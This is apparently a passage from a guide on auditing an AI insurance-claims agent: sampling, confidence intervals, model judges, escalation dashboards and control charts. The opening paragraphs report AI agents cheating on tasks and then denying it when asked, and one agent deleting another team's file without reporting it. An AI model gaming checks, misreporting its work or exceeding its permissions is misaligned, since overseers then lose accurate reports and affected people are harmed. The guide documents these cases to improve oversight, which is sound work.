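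Some agents also take shortcuts and then present the task as finished. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

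These rates don't apply to claims, where the tasks and the possible shortcuts are different. They do suggest that "done" from one model can be much less reliable than "done" from another, and an insurer can't identify the less reliable model from test accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often of these three models but had the best score in *InsClaimBench* for getting both the decision and the amount right.

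Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cybersecurity tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with 475 runs per model. It adds that reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case, and that AISI has people check the runs behind the capability results it publishes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have an ability because it completed a difficult task, when it actually exploited the task or its surroundings. Similarly, a claims agent might seem fast because it closed claims before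 customers had answered its questions.

The trace is better evidence than the agent's summary. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs in any of the incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been less likely to appear on the list.

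An insurer can also compare the agent's report with records the agent can't write to, such as the bank's list of payments or the assessor's diary. This shows whether the payment went out and whether the assessor has an appointment, but not whether the household was paid the right amount.

### Appeals

Appeals come from customers, so the agent can't make them look better than they are, but they arrive late. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots in 2025. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, gets feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or hold-ups in patients' approvals. An insurer's own agent also gets feedback late, since a household may take months to appeal.

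The litigation over nH Predict shows why the reversal rate on appeal is a poor measure of errors across all decisions. nH Predict is a predictive model, not an agent, that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota federal court in November 2023, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it to deny care that patients' doctors considered necessary. They also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, and they present this as a 90% error rate, although it covers only the denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge made no finding on how often the model was wrong.

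The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial, a figure that matters more for measurement. Suppose both figures are exact and an insurer issues 100,000 denials. Customers appeal 200 of them and win 180. The insurer then knows that 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right, but nothing about the other 99,800. The share of wrong denials could be as low as 0.18% or as high as 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate below 90%, but many people with strong cases are too ill or too discouraged to try. The insurer can't tell from the appeals which effect is larger, or learn anything about the claims it wrongly paid.

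An appeal can also succeed because the customer included a new document, in which case the first decision may have been correct on the evidence available at the time. Appeals can't replace a random sample, but they are still worth reading one by one, since each reversal is a wrong or doubtful decision that somebody has already examined.

### Drawing the sample and deciding it again

The supervisor and the risk team first define which claims the audit covers. For the invented insurer, this might be every household claim that the agent closed in September without review, including refusals and those closed because the customer stopped replying. An audit of only paid claims would miss all wrongful refusals, as well as customers who gave up after the agent's third request for the same invoice.

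The risk team takes the full list from the claims system and uses a random number generator to choose 400 claims, so that each has the same chance of selection. A person who tries to pick a fair mix will tend to choose claims that look interesting or are quick to check. The team also has to keep files that are hard to judge in the sample. If 12 files are missing photographs and experts can't decide those claims, replacing them with complete files would hide any errors in them. Suppose the experts find 16 errors among the other 388 claims. The sample then contains between 16 and 28 errors, or 4% to 7%, and the report should give that range.

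Next, somebody removes the agent's decision, the payment and the letter from the expert's copy, because an expert who sees a plausible refusal may look for reasons to agree with it. The copy also shouldn't show whether a reviewer handled the claim, because experts might check reviewed claims more or less closely than the others.

The expert decides the claim using the insurer's written definition of a correct decision, and somebody compares the result with what the agent decided in September. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can produce a different output or take different steps when given the same input twice, so rerunning it on the old files wouldn't work. The expert may also find that the file has too little information to decide the claim. For example, if the agent refused a claim for a slow leak without asking when the household could have noticed it, the insurer has to ask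 the customer now.

A second expert then helps to settle the disagreements between the first expert and the agent, and only confirmed mistakes count as errors.

### What 400 claims can show

At the invented insurer, the experts confirm 16 errors in the 400 accepted claims, so the estimated error rate is 16/400 = 4%. Another random sample of 400 might contain 11 errors or 22, so the supervisor needs a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, is:

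(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of claims in it, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.04 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.4%, which corresponds to between about 170 and 450 wrong decisions out of 7,000 accepted claims. If the insurer drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

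Textbooks often teach a simpler interval, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.1% to 5.9% here. It fails when errors are rare. If the experts found no errors in the 400 claims, it would run from 0% to 0%, implying certainty that the agent never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 1%.

| Illustrative audit | Errors found | 95% Wilson interval | Experts' time at 30 minutes a claim |
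|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims | 4 | 1.6–9.8% | 50 hours |
| 400 claims | 16 | 2.5–6.4% | 200 hours |
| 1,600 claims | 64 | 3.1–5.1% | 800 hours |

Halving the width of the interval requires checking about four times as many claims. The width depends very little on how many claims the insurer handles, so an insurer with 70,000 accepted claims a month would also get an interval of about 2.5% to 6.4% from a sample of 400. Small insurers therefore have to check a much larger share of their claims to get the same precision.

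A supervisor who has promised to keep errors below 5% can't conclude from this audit's estimate of 4% that the agent meets the target. The insurer could audit more claims, or decide beforehand that the top of the interval has to be below the target, so that a wide interval counts against the agent. A result of 5% the next month wouldn't by itself mean that the agent had got worse, which is why supervisors use control limits to judge changes over time.

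The interval also describes only September's claims, and a storm in October could change the error rate substantially. The calculation treats the experts' answers as correct, so if both experts rely on the same outdated clause, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting their mistake.

The insurer audits escalated claims in the same way, comparing the expert's decision with the reviewer's. Suppose it draws 200 of the 3,000 and finds 16 wrong, or 8%. To get the error rate for all 10,000 claims, it weights each result by the share of claims in that group:

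0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% = 5.2%

This matches the insurer's combined reliability of 94.8%, which is an error rate of 5.2%, with an interval of roughly 3.4% to 7.0%. Adding the samples together would give 32 errors in 600 claims, or 5.3%. The two rates are close only because the insurer happened to sample the two groups in nearly the right proportions.

### Sampling by claim type and value

A simple random sample contains few claims of any rare kind. If 400 of the 7,000 accepted claims are refusals, a sample of 400 will contain about 23 of them. If two of those are wrong, the interval for the error rate among refusals would run from about 2% to 27%, which is too wide to help decide whether the agent should keep refusing claims alone. The insurer can instead divide the accepted claims into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. It can then audit a larger share of the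 claims in groups that are small, or where mistakes are more common or more costly, as long as it corrects for the unequal shares afterwards.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer divides its accepted claims into small and larger ones and audits 200 from each group. Each audited small claim then represents 30 claims, and each audited larger claim represents five.

| Illustrative audit by value | Accepted claims | Audited | Errors found | Estimated wrong decisions | Average wrong amount | Estimated money paid wrongly |
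|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | 6,000 | 200 | 6 (3%) | 180 | $100 | $18,000 |
| $500 or more | 1,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 100 | $450 | $45,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 400 | 26 | 280 (4%) | $225 | $63,000 |

Dividing the 26 errors by 400 claims would give 6.5%, well above the true 4%, because larger claims, where the agent errs more often, make up half of the sample but only a seventh of the work. If the agent did worse on small claims instead, the unweighted figure would be too low and could hide a problem.

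The last columns show why the supervisor should report the number of wrong decisions and the amount of money in error separately. The larger claims account for 36% of the wrong decisions but 71% of the money in error. If the insurer pays out $1.95 million on accepted claims in the month, the money in error equals 3.2% of that, while 4% of decisions are wrong. An insurer that looked only at money would put most of its effort into the larger claims and might ignore 180 households with small losses, even though $100 matters more to some of them than $450 does to the insurer.

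The wrong amount is the difference between what the insurer paid and what it should have paid, so a wrongful refusal counts in full. Overpayments and underpayments should be added together, because subtracting them lets one household's overpayment cancel out another's loss. If the $63,000 consists of $40,000 overpaid and $23,000 underpaid, the net figure is only $17,000, or 0.9% of payments. The net figure might still matter to the finance department.

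Estimates of the dollar amount of errors are also much less stable than estimates of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose one of the audited larger claims is a $9,000 loss that the agent valued at $900. The error is $8,100, and since the audited claim represents five claims, it adds $40,500 to the estimate, almost two-thirds of the original total. The estimate can therefore depend more on whether the random sample includes that claim than on anything else in the audit.

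### Medicare's yearly audit

The US government has audited Medicare claims by random sample since 1996. Under traditional fee-for-service Medicare, contractors pay or deny claims for treatment that hospitals, doctors and suppliers have provided. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses a programme called Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) to estimate how much money the contractors pay wrongly. Checking an AI agent's work poses the same problem that CERT deals with, which is how to estimate mistakes in far more claims than anyone can read.

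CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes how CERT draws a random sample of paid and denied claims, stratified by type of claim. Staff request the medical records from whoever billed for the treatment. Nurses, doctors and certified coders decide whether the contractor should have paid, and how much. Contractors recover overpayments and make up underpayments. CMS uses statistical weights to apply the findings to all claims. Providers and patients can appeal, and final appeal decisions change the result of the audit. It seems right for an insurer's audit to use appeals the same way, to correct individual findings in a random sample.

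For the 2025 rate, CERT sampled 49,061 claims and reviewed 37,651, according to CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025). Most of the rest were hospital and other institutional claims that CERT's written rules exclude, such as those that contractors returned to the provider or didn't resolve in time.

| Type of claim | Claims reviewed | Total payments | Share of money paid wrongly | 95% interval |
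|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient hospital care | 8,750 | $118.5 billion | 3.1% | 2.8–3.5% |
| Other institutions, such as nursing facilities | 8,651 | $197.9 billion | 6.7% | 5.5–7.8% |
| Doctors, laboratories and other Part B services | 11,600 | $114.1 billion | 8.4% | 7.6–9.3% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 8,650 | $9.4 billion | 24.1% | 16.7–31.6% |
| All | 37,651 | $439.9 billion | 6.6% | 5.9–7.2% |

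Equipment and supplies make up 23% of the reviewed claims but only 2% of the money. Weighting the four rates by the number of claims reviewed instead of by money would give this category too much influence and raise the average from 6.6% to about 10.4%.

The intervals show that error rates measured in money can be imprecise even with a large sample. CERT reviewed almost the same number of equipment claims as inpatient claims, yet the equipment interval is about 20 times as wide. The higher error rate for equipment explains only part of the difference. If CERT had simply counted wrong claims in a random sample of 8,650 and found that 24.1% were wrong, the interval would extend less than one percentage point either side. Most of the extra width probably comes from a few sampled claims that involve large sums or represent many others, like the $9,000 claim at the invented insurer.

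CERT also shows that the share of claims with errors can differ widely from the share of money paid improperly. It found errors in 36% of the inpatient claims it reviewed from skilled nursing facilities (584 of 1,624), but only 11.8% of the money paid to such facilities was improper. The most common cause was a payment level that the records didn't support, which often makes only part of the payment improper. A nursing facility's manager and a taxpayer could reasonably care about different figures.

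From 1996 to 2002, the government's audits used about 6,000 claims, which CMS describes as too few to give error rates by contractor, type of service or type of provider. An insurer that audits 400 claims a month faces the same limit. It can use each month's result to track the agent's overall error rate, and combine 12 months of results to compare types of claim. If the error rate stayed at 4%, a year's 4,800 audited claims would give an interval of about 3.5% to 4.6%, and each common type would have enough claims for a useful estimate.

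The insurer shouldn't copy the way CERT treats missing records. If a provider sends no records within 75 days, or 60 days from the 2026 report onwards, CERT counts an error. Missing or insufficient records account for 65% of the money CERT classes as improper. Some of those payments were probably for treatment that patients needed and received, and CMS says the rate mainly measures compliance with the rules. Counting missing records as errors makes sense for a government that wants providers to keep records, but an insurer that wants to know how often its agent is wrong should report "wrong" and "impossible to tell" separately, because the remedies are different.

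CMS acknowledges that an audit of records can also miss a well-documented fraud. If an insurer's expert sees only the agent's file, the expert may accept the same forged invoice that the agent did. CERT at least asks for records that the contractor may not have seen when it paid. An insurer could also gather outside evidence for part of its sample, for example by phoning the repairer to confirm a quote.

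The most serious drawback of CERT as a model is its delay. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* reports an improper payment rate of 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, for fiscal year 2025, but this covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024. An agent that starts applying outdated policy wording could refuse thousands of claims during a delay that long.

### Correcting a model judge

A model judge could grade all 7,000 accepted claims overnight, but Pan and colleagues found that most organisations hadn't left the checking to a judge alone. Of the 31 people who answered their survey question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work and 52% used model judges. Every team they interviewed that used a judge also had people review the work. In two cases, including the one whose agent seeks insurers' approval, the judge scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed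 the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is the important part of this design, because without it nobody would find the errors the judge makes with high confidence. The study is weak evidence of how common such arrangements are, because the study's sample was small, came largely from the researchers' own networks and dates from 2025.

The share of decisions the judge flags is a poor estimate of the agent's error rate. For example, the invented insurer's judge might flag only 70% of wrong decisions, along with 5% of correct ones.

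| Illustrative judge, 7,000 accepted claims | Judge flags the claim | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | 196 | 84 | 280 |
| Decision is correct | 336 | 6,384 | 6,720 |
| Total | 532 | 6,468 | 7,000 |

The judge flags 532 claims, or 7.6%, almost twice the true error rate. It wrongly flags only 5% of correct decisions, but there are so many of these that most of its flags are false alarms. If experts check every flag and count only the confirmed errors, they get 196, or 2.8%, which is too low because the judge missed another 84. NIST, the US standards agency, faced this second problem when it used a transcript review tool to search for cheating by AI agents. People validated every reported case, but the tool could still have missed some cheating. NIST therefore presents its figures as detections by the tool and makes no absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

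An insurer that knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the count. Let θ be the true error rate, s the share of wrong decisions that the judge flags, and t the share of correct decisions that it passes. The share of all claims it flags, f, consists of the errors it catches and its false alarms:

f = s·θ + (1 − t)·(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

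θ = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

At the invented insurer, this is (0.076 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.026 / 0.65 = 4%.

The result depends on accurate values of s and t, and when errors are rare, a small mistake in t changes it a lot. If the insurer believes that its judge passes 93% of correct decisions when it really passes 95%, the formula gives an error rate of about 1% instead of 4%. If it believes the figure is 96%, the formula gives 5.5%. If it believes the figure is below 92.4%, the estimated error rate is negative, so the mistake is obvious.

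The insurer can measure s and t only on claims that experts have also decided, so it still needs an audit. The audit of 400 claims found only 16 wrong decisions. If the judge flagged 11 of them, its estimated catch rate would be 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 86%. The insurer also has to measure both rates again after changing the judge, the agent or the policy wording, because a judge that detects wrong sums may be useless for detecting a new kind of wrongful refusal.

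In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge grades all the claims and experts decide a random sample. The insurer then corrects the judge's overall error rate by the difference between the judge's and the experts' rates in that sample. Suppose the judge flags 7.6% of all 7,000 claims. Among the 400 audited claims, it flags 30, or 7.5%, while the experts find errors in 4%. Subtracting the difference of 3.5 percentage points from 7.6% gives a corrected overall rate of 4.1%.

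With this judge, the basic method is worse than ignoring the judge. The judge's false alarms add enough noise to widen the uncertainty from about 1.9 percentage points either side to 2.4. A later version of the method gives the judge less weight if its verdicts often differ from the experts'. Here the best weight is about a third, and using the judge at that weight reduces the uncertainty as much as auditing about 115 more claims would. That would save the insurer almost 60 hours a month, provided that running the judge costs less than the experts' time.

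The insurer can gain more by using the judge to decide which claims the experts see. It treats the 532 flagged claims and the 6,468 passed claims as two strata, and draws 100 at random from the first and 300 from the second. Suppose the experts find 37 errors among the flagged claims and 4 among the passed ones. Weighting each group by its size gives:

(532 × 37/100 + 6,468 × 4/300) / 7,000 = 4.0%

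The interval is roughly 2.6% to 5.4%. A simple random audit would need about 750 claims to be this precise. The estimate doesn't depend on assumed values of s and t, because experts check both groups. If the judge gets worse, the interval widens but the estimate remains unbiased.

This design also gives the supervisor 41 wrong decisions to learn from instead of 16. The four that the judge passed deserve the most attention because each represents more than 20 others that neither the judge nor a reviewer would have stopped.

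## Tracking errors, escalations and overrides over time

The invented insurer learns from its September audit that its agent is wrong on about 4% of accepted claims. To find out whether the agent is getting worse, the supervisor has to compare that result with those from other months, and with figures that are available sooner, such as the number of claims waiting for a reviewer. The comparison is difficult because some of these figures change for reasons unrelated to the agent, and a serious fault may barely affect them.

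### A small dashboard

The supervisor needs nine figures. Each has an owner who must explain changes in the figure, and a written denominator, because a percentage without one is easy to misread.

| Figure | What to count | Divided by | Delay | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited error rate | Accepted claims that the experts find wrong | Accepted claims in the audit | 2–4 weeks after the month ends | Risk team |
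| Escalation rate, by reason | Claims passed to a reviewer for that reason | All claims received | 1 day | Supervisor |
| Missed escalations | The agent's wrong proposals on accepted claims | All its wrong proposals, estimated from the audits | 2–4 weeks | Risk team |
| Needless escalations | Claims escalated for low confidence on which the agent was right | All claims escalated for low confidence | 2–4 weeks | Supervisor |
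| Overrides, by kind | Proposals that reviewers changed | Proposals that reviewers decided | 1 day | Head of the review team |
| Queue age | The waiting time that 90% of queued claims are below | Not a ratio; covers every claim in the queue | None | Head of the review team |
| Reopened claims | Claims reopened within 90 days | Claims closed in the same month | 90 days | Supervisor |
| Complaints | Complaints within 90 days of a decision | Decisions made in that month | 90 days | Complaints team |
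| Appeals | Appeals the customer wins | Refusals and reductions made in that month | 6 months or more | Complaints team |

At the invented insurer, the agent makes 1,200 wrong proposals a month and settles 280 of those claims alone, so it misses 23% of the escalations it should have made. Needless escalations are harder to count. If the insurer treats every proposal that reviewers leave unchanged as correct, the agent appears to have been right on 2,300 of the 3,000 escalated claims. That figure is too high because reviewers miss a quarter of the agent's errors, and the agent was actually right on 2,080. The count should use the experts' answers and leave out the 1,200 claims that fixed triggers send to a person whether or not the agent is right.

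The last three figures count claims by the month of the decision, because counting complaints by the month they arrive can distort the complaint rate. Suppose 1% of decisions lead to a complaint two months later, and a storm doubles one month's decisions to 20,000. The 200 resulting complaints arrive in a month with only 10,000 decisions. Dividing that month's complaints by its decisions gives 2%, so the agent's complaint rate seems to have doubled even though it is still 1%.

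Commercial dashboards often leave out the audited error rate. Microsoft's *Monitor leads handled by the Sales Qualification Agent* describes a supervisor's dashboard for an agent that sorts potential customers, and gives a formula for every measure. In one mode, the "handling rate" is the share of leads that the agent either hands to a salesperson or rejects as unsuitable, so a wrong rejection raises the rate as much as a correct one. If a supervisor notices the mistake and reassigns the lead, the dashboard moves it to the leads "handed over to sellers", where the correction looks like normal work.

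### Why the escalation rate rises

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, treats a rising escalation rate as an early warning that an agent's abilities are declining. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that mix people and agents, similarly sets escalation rates by capability, from 3% for the least capable agents to 1% for the most capable. The range comes from real usage data, but the link to capability is an assumption.

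In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model received the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on cases of that kind, made its prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. All eight escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. This is some evidence that a supervisor has reason to worry if the same model, with the same instructions, starts to escalate more of the same kinds of claims.

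The models had very different thresholds for escalating, though. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano still escalated half at about 91%. An insurer that replaced one with the other could see its escalation rate jump even if the agent's accuracy stayed the same. These are small models by the standards of late 2026 and the questions had only two answers, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to claims. Model size didn't predict the thresholds, so the insurer has to measure them for each new model.

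The mix of claims can also change the escalation rate. Suppose the invented insurer normally escalates 48% of storm claims and 28% of other claims. If storm claims are 10% of the total, the overall rate is 30%. If a storm raises their share to 40%, the overall rate rises to 36%, even though the agent treats each type of claim as before.

| Cause of a rising escalation rate | Where the rise appears | Errors among accepted claims |
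|---|---|---|
| The agent has become worse at the work | Several claim types and reasons | Probably rise |
| A new model or prompt makes the agent more cautious | Low confidence only, from the release date | Level or falling |
| A storm changes the mix of claims | The total, but not the rate within each type | Can rise if accepted storm claims are harder |
| The insurer adds a trigger or lowers a limit | One reason, from a known date | Level or falling |
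| A document or weather search fails | Missing evidence, from a particular hour | Rise if the agent goes ahead without the evidence |
| Claimants submit more forged documents | Fraud alerts | Uncertain, since experts may accept the same forgeries |

Recording the reason matters because equal totals can hide very different results. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao in August 2024. An agent handled 11,069 customer service chats under human supervision, and people took over from the agent in 65% of them. The researchers compared each group with similar chats that people had handled throughout.

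| Reason for the takeover | Share of chats | Duration | Customer rating (out of 5) | Repeat contact within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The worker decided to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
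| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |

If a tenth of the chats had moved from the first row to the second, the escalation rate would still have been 65%, but many more customers would have been unhappy and had to ask again. A rise in the third row might be an improvement, because those workers stepped in earlier. The comparison is imperfect because matching can't rule out that the frustrated customers had harder problems to begin with.

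### Why a falling rate can be worse

Suppose a new model gives higher confidence scores, and the invented insurer's escalation rate falls from 30% to 25%. The agent is wrong on 100 of the 500 claims a month that no longer reach a reviewer. Reviewers would have corrected 75 of those errors and wrongly changed about 2 of the 400 correct decisions, leaving about 27 wrong. Without review, all 100 errors remain, about 73 more than before.

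Almost every figure on the dashboard improves. Reviewers save 250 hours, the queue gets shorter, customers hear back sooner, and there are fewer overrides. But the audited error rate rises from 4% to about 5.1%, which a supervisor could easily dismiss as chance variation in one month's sample.

Overconfidence of this kind seems to be common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the accuracy information. This confidence was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Roitman also warns that a very low escalation rate can be a sign of an overconfident agent. It makes sense to set both a lower and an upper limit on the escalation rate, and to investigate when it crosses either.

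### Two kinds of override

Reviewers override an agent when they reword a cold letter and when they reverse a refusal, but only in the second case have they found a wrong decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard record that distinguishes the two. CHAP is a draft format, published in June 2026, for storing what people and agents do on shared work. Each override record holds the agent's original output, the reviewer's changes and reason, and a field called `intent_preserved`. The field is true if the reviewer kept the decision and expressed it better, and false if the reviewer replaced the decision.

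Many refining overrides suggest that the agent decides well but communicates badly, so the insurer should work on the letter templates or the instructions about tone. Many replacing overrides suggest that the agent's judgement is poor, so the insurer should change the documents the agent retrieves, the rules it follows or the range of claims it may decide.

All 700 monthly overrides at the invented insurer change the outcome. If reviewers also rewrite 400 letters a month without changing the decision, the combined override rate is 37%. A better template that cuts the rewrites to 100 would lower the rate to 27%. The agent would seem much improved, even though it would make as many wrong decisions as before.

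CHAP doesn't define where refining ends and replacing begins, and its own example is ambiguous. A reviewer softens a reply about a damaged order and also tells the customer that she has requested a goodwill credit. The record lists the intent as preserved, though requesting a credit could be seen as changing the financial decision. An insurer can avoid this ambiguity by using its written definition of a correct decision. An override then counts as replacing if the reviewer changes whether the insurer pays, or changes the amount by more than the stated tolerance.

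Shahid and colleagues also warn against assuming that overrides are correct, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent. About 10 of the invented insurer's 700 overrides replace a correct proposal with a wrong one. Overrides are more useful for finding patterns, and CHAP suggests grouping them by model version, type of task and policy reference. For example, if 40 overrides that replace a proposal all cite the same clause, that would be a good reason to review the clause.

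### Control charts

The audited error rate will change every month even if the agent doesn't, because each sample contains different claims. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends that hospitals use control charts for this problem in medical AI. It distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change. A control chart plots a figure over time with limits around its usual range. A point outside the limits is probably due to a special cause, so somebody should investigate.

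The standard chart for a percentage is the p chart. SAS's *PCHART Statement* explains that its limits lie a chosen number of standard errors above and below the baseline. The usual number is three. If p is the baseline error rate and n the number of audited claims, the upper limit is:

p + 3·√(p(1 − p)/n)

At the invented insurer, p is 4% and n is 400, so the standard error is 0.98 percentage points and the upper limit is about 6.9%. The chart therefore signals at 28 or more errors in a month, compared with the usual 16. If the agent hasn't changed, this happens by chance in about one month in 300. If the true error rate doubles to 8%, the chart has about an 80% chance of signaling in the first month and about a 96% chance of signaling within two months.

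A limit at two standard errors would catch 94% of doublings in the first month, but it would also give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. That might be acceptable for an insurer with staff to investigate. The supervisor should choose the limit before seeing the results, because a chart whose limit is moved after a bad month is no longer a reliable check.

There is also a lower limit of about 1.1%. A month with four errors or fewer could mean that the agent has improved, that the experts have become lenient, or that somebody has drawn the sample from easy claims.

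The chart depends on an accurate baseline. One audit of 400 claims is too imprecise to provide one, so the insurer should combine data from several stable months before it fixes the limits.

### The water-damage fault on the chart

In the water-damage fault described earlier, the agent keeps applying an old exclusion to customers whose renewed policies cover hidden leaks. Suppose that 350 of the 7,000 accepted claims each month involve water damage and that, once enough policies have renewed, the fault raises the error rate among them from 4% to 40%. Wrong decisions on these claims rise from 14 to 140 a month. Wrong decisions on all accepted claims rise from 280 to 406 a month, and the overall error rate rises from 4% to 5.8%.

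A typical audit would now find 23 errors, below the 28 needed to trigger the alarm. The chart has about an 18% chance of signalling each month, so detection would take more than five months on average, while an extra 126 households get the wrong answer each month. In practice, the problem would be even harder to detect at first, because policies renew throughout the year and the error rate would climb gradually. The escalation rate wouldn't reveal it either, because the agent is confident in the clause it has found and so wouldn't escalate these cases.

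Splitting the audit by claim type makes the fault obvious. About 20 of the 400 audited claims would involve water damage. The experts would normally find one error or none among these, but with the fault they would find about eight. For 20 claims, the same three-standard-error formula gives an upper limit of 17%, so four errors trigger an alert. If the fault is present, the chance of an alert in the first month is about 98%.

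Charting each type of claim separately produces more false alarms. If the insurer divides its accepted claims into 20 types of equal size and audits 20 claims of each type a month, a healthy type reaches four errors in about 0.7% of months. Across all 20 types, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% a month, or roughly one every seven months instead of one every 25 years.

| Illustrative rule for 20 claim types | False alarm somewhere, per month | Catches a rise to 40% in one type, first month | Catches a doubling to 8% in one type, first month |
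|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 4 errors in 20 | 14% | 98% | 7% |
| Alarm at 5 errors in 20 | 2% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring five errors removes most of the false alarms and still finds the water-damage fault 95% of the time. Both rules are nearly useless for detecting a doubled error rate within one claim type, because 20 claims are too few. The insurer could also keep the more sensitive rule and audit another 50 claims of the same type after each alarm. A type without a fault would have about two errors in those 50 claims, and one with a fault as serious as the water-damage fault would have about 20. At 30 minutes a claim, checking false alarms would take a little over 40 hours a year, which seems a small amount of work.

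*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) addresses the general form of this problem, in which a model goes wrong in one region of its work and checking each answer is expensive. Its method spends part of the checking budget on cases close to earlier large errors, with the rest weighted towards regions that nobody has checked for a long time. It then tracks the average of the largest errors, so that good results elsewhere don't hide a local fault. The method did well on synthetic data and British electricity prices. Claims decisions are messier, but an insurer could borrow the idea by keeping 300 random audits a month to measure the overall error rate and targeting the other 100 in this way.

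Knowing what has changed is the insurer's best guide to where to look for errors. The claims unit knew that the wording would change on 1 July, so it could have audited 50 water-damage claims on renewed policies as soon as there were enough of them. It could also have predicted the number of refusals. Suppose the new wording should eventually cut refusals for slow leaks from 150 a month to 24. If the agent kept applying the old wording, a chart of refusals alone would stay flat at 150 and look healthy. Feng and colleagues suggest charting the difference between each observation and its expected value when a source of variation is known. Here, that difference would grow with every month of renewals. This check needs no expert time and is available the next day.

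### Cumulative charts for slow changes

A p chart tests each month separately. If the error rate rises from 4% to 5%, as it roughly did with the overconfident model, the chart signals in only about 5% of months. Five months with 20 errors each would all look ordinary, although together they are fairly strong evidence of a change.

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to add up such evidence and combines them in one chart for 45 surgeons in Lyon. The simpler way is to plot the running total of observed errors minus expected errors. If 16 errors are expected each month and audits find 20, the total reaches +20 after five months. This total is easy to read, and if 400 of every 7,000 claims are audited, multiplying it by 17.5 (7,000 / 400) gives an estimate of 350 extra wrong decisions across all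 claims.

The simple chart's weakness is that good months offset later bad ones. After a year at 3%, the line would stand at −48. The water-damage fault adds about 7 errors a month, so the line would take almost seven months to return to zero.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, removes that credit by never letting the total fall below zero. If x is this month's number of errors, the new total S is:

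S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The allowance k is set between the normal number of errors and the number the insurer wants to detect. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends the halfway point, so k is 18 for detecting a rise from 16 errors a month to 20. In normal months, the total tends to shrink by two a month until it reaches zero, but at 20 errors a month it tends to grow by two. If the alarm is set to go off when the total exceeds 16, false alarms are about as rare as on the p chart.

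| True error rate | p chart, chance of an alarm each month | p chart, average wait | CUSUM, approximate average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 0.3% | About 25 years | About 25 years |
| 5% | 5% | 21 months | 8 months |
| 5.8% (water-damage fault) | 18% | 5–6 months | 4 months |
| 8% | 80% | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |

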